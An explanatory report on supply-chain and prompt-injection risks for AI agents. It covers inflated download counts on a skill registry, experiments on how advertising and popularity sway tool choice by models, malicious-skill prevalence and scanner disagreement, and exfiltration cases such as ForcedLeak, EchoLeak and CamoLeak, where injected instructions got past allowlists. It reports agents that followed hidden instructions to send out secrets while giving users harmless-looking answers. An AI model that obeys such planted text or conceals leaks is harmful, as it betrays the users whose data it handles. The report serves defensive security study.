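If a registry uses popularity to rank its listings, a false count can move a listing up the search results as well as make it look better. ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, uses stars and downloads to improve skills' ranking and visibility, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

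In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, tested whether download counts can be trusted by publishing a skill for the agent then called Clawdbot. The skill, "What Would Elon Do", promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, and O'Reilly gave it 4,000 fake downloads. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that people who used the skill saw a message saying they had been harmlessly hacked. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment, according to the technology site The Stack.

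MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, wrote that the demonstration achieved "4,000+ downloads within a single hour". Those were the false downloads, and the number of real users could have been very small. Actual criminals were also using the registry, and in early February OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* (2026) reported a growing number of malicious skills.

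O'Reilly told 404 Media that a supply-chain attacker is "hijacking trust they've already placed in someone else". That describes the malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace better than it describes O'Reilly's own experiment, in which nobody had earned any trust. The experiment was closer to reputation seeding, but without the period of good behaviour.

On January 26, O'Reilly, posting on GitHub as orlyjamie (2026), proposed a fix to limit how many repeat downloads the registry counted. O'Reilly warned that anonymous download counts would still be unreliable and recommended giving more weight to stars and installations, which require users to log in. A login requirement makes cheating harder, but the roughly 301,000 accounts in the fake-star campaigns all had GitHub logins.

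Silverfort, an identity security vendor, repeated the experiment in March with a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. By then ClawHub's normal download process no longer counted repeat downloads, but Silverfort found another flaw that let it raise the count without limit. Its *Hijacking trust* reports that the skill reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Each run secretly sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's network name.

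One user can account for many runs, because an assistant that manages someone's calendar may use the same skill many times a day. If each copy ran ten times, 3,900 runs would mean 390 copies. The spread of cities suggests at least several dozen. Silverfort had no comparison skill with an honest download count, so its figures don't show how many of these people would have installed the skill anyway. A new skill with no downloads would probably have attracted few of them. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report on March 16.

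Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for handling email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub and picked Silverfort's skill, explaining that it had the highest score. ClawHub bases that score partly on how well a skill matches the search and partly on its downloads. This was a single trial, and Silverfort did not report repeating it with an accurate download count. The agent might have made the same choice because the description suited the request, and a model's explanation of its decision isn't always reliable.

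If the relevance score did determine the agent's choice, the agent was relying on the registry's ranking and only indirectly on the download count. Teaching a model to distrust download counts might not help then, because the model receives a relevance score, possibly without any indication that downloads are part of it.

One published skill, Clawhub Search & Verify, hid its reliance on popularity even more thoroughly by labelling other skills "Trusted" if they had more than 1,000 downloads. In May, ClawHub (2026) published its own automated audit of the skill, which warned that a popular but unsafe skill could receive this label. O'Reilly's skill would have qualified with its 4,000 false downloads, and so would Silverfort's, for which the company had requested more than 20,000.

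ClawHub now also keeps an install count that is harder to inflate. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, the count includes each logged-in user only once per skill, however often they reinstall it. Uninstalling a skill does not lower the count, so a skill that turned malicious could lose most of its users and still look popular. OpenClaw's advice on installing skills puts the security audit first but still lists downloads and stars among the "trust signals" to review.

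### Does praise change which tool a model picks?

A provider that cannot inflate its tool's download count can still write that the tool is popular. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether such claims make models more likely to choose a tool. In each trial, a model received one user request and two tool listings, and had to call one of the tools. The listings described the same function and differed in one respect, such as an added sentence of praise. Wang ran every trial with the listings in both orders so that a preference for the first listing would not distort the results.

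The main tests used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang set the hypotheses and planned the analysis before collecting the data. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a tool's chance of being picked.

| Change | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A superlative, such as "world-class" | +31 | +39 |
| A claim that developers like the tool | +18 | +16 |
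| A claim that experts endorse it | +7 | +24 |
| A promise of happy users | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| A checkable specification | +28 | +40 |
| First place instead of second, with identical listings | +72 | +72 |

With all four kinds of praise, the tool's share rose from 53% to 96% on nano and from 47% to 90% on mini. Wang then ran the tests once on types of tool held back from the main analysis, and the combined praise still added 35 points on nano and 31 on mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically clear effect there, but those smaller tests could have missed effects below about 16 points.

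A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, did about as well as a single superlative. A buyer would want the specification to count for more, but the models' behaviour is partly reasonable because they couldn't check anything during the trial, so the specification was just another claim by the provider. In an exploratory test with other descriptions, adding invented statistics and endorsements to sales copy made almost no further difference.

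Praise had less effect when it conflicted with the user's needs. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required country or language, however much praise its listing contained. But combined praise made both models more likely to choose a tool whose numerical limit was too low. The share of trials in which this happened rose from 16% to 51% for nano and from 0% to 21% for mini. For example, when the task involved a 300-megabyte file, nano chose a tool with a 5-megabyte limit half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang compared these kinds of limit after seeing the data, so the comparison needs another test.

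The models also mostly avoided praised tools that would collect unnecessary personal data. With praise, nano chose such tools only three points more often, and mini never chose one. But the models could see in the listings what the tools would collect, and the user had said that no personal data was needed. A dishonest provider would leave the data collection out of the listing, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did.

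An earlier, exploratory set of experiments tested more models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a tool with a sales-heavy description over one with a neutral description about 68% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did so about 95% of the time. A "Sponsored" label reduced the sales-heavy tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models, but a warning that some tools came from commercial partners clearly changed only Claude's choices. Claude also preferred the second of two identical listings, while the other models preferred the first. A registry's operators therefore can't predict who will benefit from a given position without knowing which model is choosing.

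Changing the format of the listings helped more than the warning did. When the listings showed limits as separate fields and left out the sales text, nano chose the tool that could handle a numerical requirement 88% of the time, up from 49%, and mini did so 100% of the time, up from 89%. Providers are unlikely to drop the praise on their own because, as Wang points out, each one gains by praising its tool regardless of what the others do, even though nobody has an advantage once they all do it.

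The results are provisional because independent raters had not finished checking whether any of the praise contained factual claims. Larger models may also be harder to sway, since the mini model was less likely than the smaller nano model to choose a tool that could not do the job.

### Models in the Music Lab

A download count, unlike praise, records the choices of earlier users, and it can then influence the choices of later ones. Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied this loop among people in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided the visitors into "worlds", most of which showed how often earlier visitors in that world had downloaded each song. When the counts were visible, hits became bigger and harder to predict, and a song could succeed in one world and fail in another.

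Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted the experiment to language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They generated 48 new songs so that no model could already know which were popular, and gave the models titles and lyrics instead of audio. Each agent received an age, gender, country and taste in music. It chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Then the next agent in that world took its turn.

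For each of 13 models, one world of 1,440 agents showed no recommendation counts. Eight worlds of 720 agents each listed the songs in random order, with the number of recommendations beside each title. Another eight worlds of the same size showed the counts too, but listed the most recommended songs first. All 168,480 agents acted one at a time and did not talk to each other.

The world without counts showed what a model's agents preferred when they chose independently. To measure how far choices in the other worlds departed from these preferences, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i)), where p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations when agents can see the counts and q(i) is its share when they cannot. D is 0 if every song's two shares are the same.

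On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when the counts appeared in random order and four times when the most popular songs came first. The measure, D, gives extra weight to unlikely hits, so a ninefold divergence does not mean that nine times as many agents were misled. A song that rises from a 1% share to 10% adds 0.23 to D, while one that rises from 11% to 20% adds 0.12.

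Models also varied widely around these averages. Those that reason step by step before answering generally stayed closer to their independent preferences. When the most popular songs were listed first, GPT-5 diverged from its independent preferences about as much as people did from theirs, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as much. In the same condition, models that scored higher on a general capability test tended to diverge less (rank correlation of −0.85). Today's most capable models are newer than any in the study and may follow the crowd less.

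Early choices had a lasting influence. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later recommendations better than the songs' independent appeal did. This was also true for 12 of the 13 models when the order was random, whereas among people it was true only when the list was sorted.

Hashemi and colleagues then compared the first and second halves of each world. In 15 of the 16 worlds in the human experiment, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half, so good songs were recovering from a poor start. The models showed no consistent recovery, and with sorted lists their average change was close to zero. Longer runs might have given a different result.

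The comparison with people is rough because the human visitors heard different songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the random-order condition, they saw a grid instead of a list. The researchers call the human data a qualitative benchmark and say that a proper comparison would require people to do the same task as the models. The differences between models are better supported because every model had the same songs and instructions.

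### Do agents make the same mistakes as people?

People and models both treat popularity as evidence of quality, even when it reflects little more than an early lead. An attacker could try to create that lead with fake downloads. Hashemi and colleagues used only accurate counts, so they did not test this, but there is no obvious reason to expect a model to respond differently to fake counts if it can't distinguish them from real ones.

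Models seem to differ from people in how strongly they follow a count and how well they recover from a bad start. But recovering as people do would not necessarily expose a malicious tool. Listeners can tell when a popular song is dull, but postmark-mcp worked perfectly as a mail tool while it copied its users' messages. More downloads and good reviews would only have made such a tool look safer.

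First place in the list had a larger effect than any praise in Wang's trials, but most of the models in the music study showed little preference for any position when there were no counts. People in the Music Lab had a much stronger preference for certain positions than those models did. The two model experiments probably gave different results because Wang's identical listings left the models with nothing else to go on, while the song titles differed and each agent had its own tastes. Consistent with this, order stopped mattering in Wang's trials when only one tool covered the country the user needed. Attackers who push a tool up a list may therefore gain most where many similar tools compete, as they do for common tasks like sending email.

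Agents may also make the same mistake together. One model can serve very many users, so a listing it tends to choose could get most of their requests at once. Each population in the music study used a single model, so the results don't show whether a mixture of models would correct itself better. The same loop could arise if agents rated one another.

Agents have the practical advantage of being able to read many listings quickly. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent examine 12 songs instead of four, the agents herded less, although the main differences between models remained. But the lyrics were part of the song, whereas a tool's description is only what its provider says about it. Reading 12 descriptions could just expose an agent to more advertising, unless it also examines each tool's code or checks who published the tool.

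## How common are malicious tools, and do scanners find them?

Since download counts and stars are weak evidence, registries and security companies also run scanners, programs that examine a tool's code and instructions for signs of danger. Most published figures on the share of tools that are dangerous come from scanners, and they range from less than 0.2% to about two-thirds, mainly because they count different things. A vulnerable tool has a weakness that somebody could exploit, usually because its developer made a mistake. A suspicious tool has features that deserve a closer look. A malicious tool is one that its publisher designed to harm or deceive. Only the share of malicious tools can be used to estimate p, the chance in the earlier formulas that a tool is malicious.

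### The ClawHub campaign

In early 2026, Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9%. Oren Yomtov, who led the work, confirmed each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills listed an extra program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware that stole passwords and other data. Many of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools.

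Koi counted 341 separate listings, but very few accounts may have published them. Koi did not say how many. Its list has long runs of skills whose names differ only in a random ending, including nearly 30 copies of one supposed tool for summarising YouTube videos. Guo and colleagues concluded that the malicious skills they had collected from public sources reflected a few large campaigns.

On February 16, Koi raised its total to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The count had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to about 7.7% because the marketplace had nearly quadrupled. Later writers have not always paired the count with the share from the same date. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, cites Cisco for a total of over 800, "roughly 20% of the registry", which would require a registry of about 4,000 skills. ClawHub must have been that size between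 Koi's two counts, but it had more than 10,700 skills when Koi counted 824 malicious ones.

*Technical Report* (2026), a study of the skill ecosystem, confirmed only 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub. This doesn't contradict Koi, because the researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. They also counted a skill again each time somebody republished it under a new name or account.

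### Counts from larger collections

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the often-quoted figure of 157 malicious skills. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two public directories, skills.rest and SkillsMP. An automated check of code and instructions flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords, and 762 did something that warranted review. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One publisher produced 85 of the 157, each imitating a different brand.

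The researchers call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. They examined a sample of 413 skills that the first check had flagged but the test had not confirmed. About 2% were real attacks that the test had missed, which suggests roughly 80 more among all the unconfirmed skills and would raise the malicious share to 0.24%. Another 93% contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test. If all skills like these were harmful, the share would be about 4%. This is unlikely, since most of the unconfirmed skills that did act suspiciously in the test turned out to be harmless, but the paper does not rule it out.

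*MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The researchers reviewed all 620 and judged 400 malicious. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills. Over the first half of 2026, the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000.

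The table compares these counts with the automated verdicts that Koc and colleagues obtained from ClawHub itself.

| Source | Date | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | February 16, 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Published March 2026 | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
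| Koc and colleagues | May 31, 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |
| ESET, via Palmer | First half of 2026 | 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.33% |

The four larger collections all had rates of between one and four malicious skills per thousand. Koi found much higher shares because one campaign had flooded a small, new registry. By contrast, the operators of skills.rest and SkillsMP fill their directories by searching GitHub for skills, so their totals include many ordinary projects. By the end of May, ClawHub had removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns and grown about sixfold, and its malicious share had dropped to 0.31%.

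When Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated their January 2026 search later that year, they found 12.6 times as many skills. Because the number of skills was rising so quickly, ESET's fivefold increase does not show that a typical skill became more dangerous.

All these shares also count every listing equally, regardless of how many people use it. One widely installed family of cloned skills, like the one Zenity found, can matter more than hundreds of malicious listings that nobody installs.

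### Where 26.1%, 7.2% and 5.5% come from

The claim that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from the same two directories. Its definition of "vulnerability" includes malicious code, careless code, and features that could enable harm, such as an unpinned dependency. The researchers tested their detection system on 200 skills that experts had labelled. It found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable by this definition. Allowing for these errors, they estimated that the true share is between 23% and 30%.

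They also reported that 5.2% of the skills, about 1,600, had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A month later, a team that included several of the same people ran the suspicious skills from a larger collection and confirmed only 157 as malicious. The later test missed some attacks, but a gap this large suggests that most of the 1,600 were not malicious. Code that reads passwords from a computer's settings looks much the same whether it is stealing them or using them to log in to a service the user has chosen.

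*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,899 open-source MCP servers, but neither the 7.2% figure nor the 5.5% figure applies to all of them. The 7.2% is the share of servers with ordinary vulnerabilities, found in 42 of the 583 checked. Those 583 were the servers with at least ten GitHub stars, according to *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026). The most common fault was a password or access key left in the code, which mainly endangers the developer who left it there.

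The 5.5% figure is based on much less data. Hasan and colleagues picked 83 of the 583 servers at random and scanned them for tool poisoning with a program from Invariant Labs, which worked on 73. It flagged four of those, or 5.5%, but with a random sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Hasan and colleagues call these cases "potential" tool poisoning. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious tool descriptions in the registry MCP.so. Four were demonstrations of the attack and the other two could make a model confuse one tool with another, so suspicious descriptions can't be counted as attacks until someone has read them.

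Later papers have misreported these figures. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) presents both percentages as results for all 1,899 servers. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) applies the 26.1% to "MCP skill registries", as if a quarter of the registries were vulnerable. It also credits the two MCP percentages to *Agent Skills in the Wild*, probably because that paper mentions them when summarising earlier work.

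Other surveys of MCP servers have produced far higher figures. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a program flagged potential vulnerabilities in 2,818 of the 4,292 servers it analysed, or 66%. The paper also gives this as 13.4% of the 21,097 listings in its full catalogue, most of which the program never analysed. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 27,123 possible flaws in 10,121 servers. Nearly a third involved tools that seemed safe alone but that an attacker could misuse in combination. The researchers tested 150 of the reported flaws by hand and confirmed 124. They warn that their total does not measure how common vulnerabilities are. It also does not show how many servers are malicious, because their analysis assumes that every publisher is honest.

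### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare enough. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of harmless skills that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged skills that are really malicious is then

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, about the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues found. A scanner that detects 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones will flag 144 malicious skills and 998 harmless ones, so only about one flagged skill in eight is malicious. Counting all 1,142 flagged skills as malicious would overstate the true number about sevenfold.

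In a test on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, about 99% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. A vendor can therefore quote an honest accuracy figure that is of little use to a registry for predicting how many of the scanner's alarms will be correct. For half the alarms in this example to be correct, the scanner would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of harmless skills.

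Real scanners have done worse than the one in the invented example. The automated check that Liu, Chen and colleagues used flagged 27 skills for every one they later confirmed as malicious. Many of the others were legitimate security tools or password managers, which need to handle sensitive data.

### Three scanners, 67,453 skills

A registry could try to reduce false alarms by acting only when several scanners agree. Koc and colleagues examined how often three scanners agreed about skills on ClawHub, using the latest public version of each skill on May 31, 2026. The first, VirusTotal, submits files to about 70 antivirus engines and to services that rate web addresses. The second, a static analysis program, searches code and text for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, relies partly on a language model to judge what a skill's instructions and permissions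 could lead to.

ClawHub's automated reviewer, ClawScan, combines the scanners' results with information about a skill's origin and gives a verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced nearly all of the verdicts. ClawScan rated 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. The table shows what share of each group the scanners had flagged.

| Scanner | All skills | Rated clean | Rated suspicious | Rated malicious |
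|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| No scanner | 47.2% | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

Together, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those scanned. For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both had flagged by the number that at least one had flagged. The result never exceeded 10.4%. A second measure, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero for every pair.

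These measures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and static analysis only 4,434, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and static analysis are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434. These two scanners mostly flagged different skills, with only 586 in common, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

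Koc and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each scanner examines. Antivirus engines check a skill's files for malware, while SkillSpector checks for instructions and permissions that could be dangerous even in an honest skill. For example, SkillSpector gave a tool for syncing meeting notes the highest risk score, 100, because it uses the login from the user's own desktop session, but ClawHub still rated the tool clean. The score reflects the risk the user accepts and doesn't imply that the publisher is malicious.

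SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills rated malicious, a much lower rate than among clean skills. This may be partly because the study counts missing results as negative. SkillSpector had no usable result for about 1,250 skills, which may include some of the malicious ones.

These data don't show which scanner was right, because the verdicts are automated and draw on the same scanner results that the study compares them with. "Malicious" also covers more than attacks on users. ClawHub gave that verdict to a browser tool that openly offered to defeat websites' bot checks, which might harm the websites without harming the person who installed it.

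The reported share of harmful skills depends on the detector. Of the same 67,453 skills, ClawHub classed 0.3% as malicious, VirusTotal classed 7.7% as dangerous, and at least one scanner flagged 53%. Koc and colleagues decline to estimate how common malicious skills are. Percentages from other surveys also mean little unless the survey names the detector and says who checked its alarms.

### What the scanners missed

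ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and ClawScan after the first reports of malware in February 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for malicious skills that ClawHub was still not blocking. Between February and May it found five, published by at most four accounts.

Three of the five delivered malware. One account published two of these on May 17. Both posed as assistants for stock and currency traders and used the same kind of false installation requirement as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly exposed the third in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, when VirusTotal rated it clean. ClawHub could have stopped that skill by acting on the published report, without better detection.

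The other two contained no conventional malware. One claimed to give advice on banks and brokers but steered users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The second had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, so that the publisher could buy a new token before everyone else at the lowest price. An antivirus engine has little to detect in either scheme, because the harm comes from the agent serving the publisher's interests instead of the user's.

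ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 did not say how many skills it had examined, so readers can't calculate a rate from its five cases. Unit 42 also isn't fully independent of Koi, because Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's security product.

*MalSkills* reports 400 confirmed malicious skills. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries, including ClawHub, that already scanned their listings. Testers have also got past scanners, as AIR did with its web-design skill.

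These cases show that scanners miss some malicious skills, but they can't be used to estimate the proportion missed, because researchers who search a public registry see few of the skills its scanners have already blocked. A scan also covers only the version it examined, so scanning Zenity's cloned skills before they turned malicious could not have caught them.

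## What happens when an agent may contact only approved domains?

Scanners miss some malicious tools, and models follow some of the malicious instructions they read, but a company can still prevent a theft by limiting where its agents may send data. The earlier formula put the chance that a tool harms its user at p × r × s, where s is the chance that the agent follows the poisoned text. Training a model to refuse such instructions lowers s. Theft also depends on a fourth factor, e, the chance that the data can then reach the attacker, which a domain allowlist lowers.

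This kind of theft requires an agent that can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The designer's invoice assistant has to open the designer's files and read what clients write, so its ability to send information out is the easiest of the three to restrict.

An agent can leak data just by requesting a web page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a site receives the full address of any page requested from it, and an attacker may get a model to put private information in that address. Loading an image also sends a request, so the user may not have to click anything.

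A model that usually refuses malicious instructions is a weak barrier against someone who can keep trying. If it refuses 99% of them and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts on one model aren't independent, but strangers can make many of them by emailing an assistant. A filter outside the model blocks requests to unapproved domains every time, even when the model has been deceived.

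Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of defence in *Silent Egress*. They tested each defence 30 times by asking an agent to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to send a secret to an outside server.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the server | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 20 | 20 |
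| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and labels | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |

The allowlist's perfect score was almost guaranteed, since the researchers chose a server clearly not on the list. The more useful result is that the hidden text fooled the model in all 30 of those runs and the secret still didn't get out. The other rows are probably a poor guide to today's best models, because the agent ran on a small one, Qwen2.5 7B, with the secret placed directly in its context. In a larger set of 480 runs without these defences, the agent contacted the attacker's server 423 times, and in 95% of the successful attacks it gave the user a harmless-looking final answer.

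### ForcedLeak

Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which adds what visitors enter in a form on the company's website to those records. In 2025 researchers at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found that a visitor could submit a prompt injection through such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the entry, the agent followed the visitor's instructions as well as the employee's and collected the email addresses of other potential customers.

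To get the addresses out of Salesforce, the researchers had to get past its Content Security Policy, the browser allowlist described earlier, which stopped Agentforce from loading images from unapproved domains. But one approved domain, with Salesforce's name in it, had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5, as The Hacker News reported. The researchers registered it and received the data on their own server. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes Noma as saying that the theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the policy.

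Expired domains have been a security problem for years, but even one with no visitors can be valuable to an attacker if it is still on an agent's allowlist. The new owner of debian-multimedia.org could reach only the computers that still contacted the old address. With ForcedLeak, nobody had to be using the expired domain, because the attacker could tell the agent to contact it.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Salesforce took back the domain, corrected its list, and began enforcing a stricter one on September 8. Noma published its findings on September 25. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, based on the damage it could have done. Any company that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead might have been exposed. Noma demonstrated the flaw but did not describe any theft by criminals.

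Salesforce responded by extending the allowlist to the agents' own output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that an administrator must now approve any outside address that an agent generates or calls, while standard Salesforce addresses remain approved by default. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, the Salesforce web app replaces an unapproved address with a placeholder before the browser can load anything from it. This replacement doesn't cover actions that an agent takes through its tools, which need other defences.

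To fix ForcedLeak, Salesforce had to find and correct the bad entry on its approved list as well as adopt the stricter rule. If the expired domain had stayed on the list, the new system would have let the same data through.

### Approved services that pass data on

An approved domain can let data out even if its owner hasn't changed. Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files, blocked images from unapproved domains, but its approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked. Microsoft had in effect assumed that data sent to one of its own domains would stay with Microsoft. The security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could exploit this by sending an employee a single email, and named the flaw EchoLeak.

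Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. "Real-world" refers to the product, since Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers before Aim disclosed it on June 11.

The same assumption failed a year later. The security company Varonis found that Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature approved a Bing service that also fetched outside addresses. Microsoft rated the resulting flaw, SearchLeak, critical and fixed it. The Next Web reported that a single click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have exposed a user's email, calendar and files. Closing one such service evidently can leave others undiscovered, and a company as large as Microsoft runs many.

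OpenAI's ChatGPT had a similar problem with redirects, which are links that start on one site and forward the visitor to another. ChatGPT checked whether an address was safe before showing a link or loading an image. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, this check always approved bing.com addresses regardless of where they led, and links in Bing's search results can forward to any site that Bing lists.

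Tenable, a security company, had reported this to OpenAI on December 10, 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists five requests for an update between January and March, and no fix when it was published. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, according to the security blog Embrace The Red. In November, Tenable said OpenAI had fixed some of the seven weaknesses in its report, but several still worked in ChatGPT 5.

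OpenAI has since switched from judging whole domains to judging exact addresses. Its agents may open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. Such an address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets because it existed independently of the conversation. For any other address, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. This resembles the 2016 web policy study's advice to approve individual scripts instead of whole hosts.

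The exact-address check also has drawbacks. A client's private billing link won't be in a public index, so an assistant that finds one in an email may have to stop and ask. Embrace The Red calls the change "a significant improvement" but says that small leaks remain possible.

GitHub had placed a similar restriction on its coding assistant, Copilot Chat, which could load outside images only through GitHub's own image service. The service accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed in advance. GitHub assumed that an attacker who couldn't alter a signed address couldn't use one to carry private data. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security disproved this in June 2025 by extracting secrets from private projects in a demonstration called CamoLeak.

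Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6. To fix it, GitHub turned off all images in Copilot Chat by August 14. Users lost a feature, but GitHub no longer had to predict every way an approved image request might reveal information.

### Sites where anyone can publish

A thief can also use an approved site to collect stolen data. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that coding agents commonly need GitHub and npm, and that both accept uploads from anyone with a free account. A deceived agent could publish a company's private files there without contacting an unapproved domain. Criminals already use well-regarded sites this way. The people who attacked Nx left stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories.

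Google Docs and the large cloud services pose the same problem. An administrator who wants an agent to reach one storage folder on Amazon's cloud may approve every address under Amazon's domain, which includes the folders of every other customer, any of whom could be an attacker. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, doesn't say how often this happens, but the weakness exists because customers of these services share a domain.

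A list that names only domains doesn't control whether an agent downloads or uploads a file, or who receives its messages. The designer's assistant might be allowed to contact only its mail provider, but that provider will deliver to any address. Approving only the mail tool's domain would not have stopped the misdirected emails in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

Pages on an approved domain can still contain prompt injections, and the list of approved domains can only limit what an injection does after the agent reads it.

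### The case for keeping a list

These failures are still evidence in favour of allowlists. Salesforce, Microsoft, OpenAI and GitHub all had controls that stopped an agent from sending data straight to a stranger's server. A successful prompt injection would have been enough to steal data without these controls, but the researchers also had to find an exception in each one, and some exceptions took considerable skill to exploit.

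The vendors could also repair an exception without making their models immune to prompt injection, which nobody knows how to do. Microsoft changed a service and GitHub removed a feature. The Hacker News quotes Salesforce calling its stricter list "a crucial defense-in-depth control" "after a successful prompt injection", which seems a fair description of a measure that assumes the model will sometimes be fooled.

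The public cases don't show how often allowlists fail, because researchers publish the attacks that get through and few people write about attempts that a list blocked. There is also no count of agents that can send data anywhere.

Allowlists work best for agents with narrow jobs. An invoice assistant may need only a handful of domains, while an agent that researches suppliers across the web needs thousands, and each added domain raises the chance that the list includes a bad one. OpenAI warns that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them without reading. A company might do better to give the research to a separate agent that has no access to private files.

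### Upkeep

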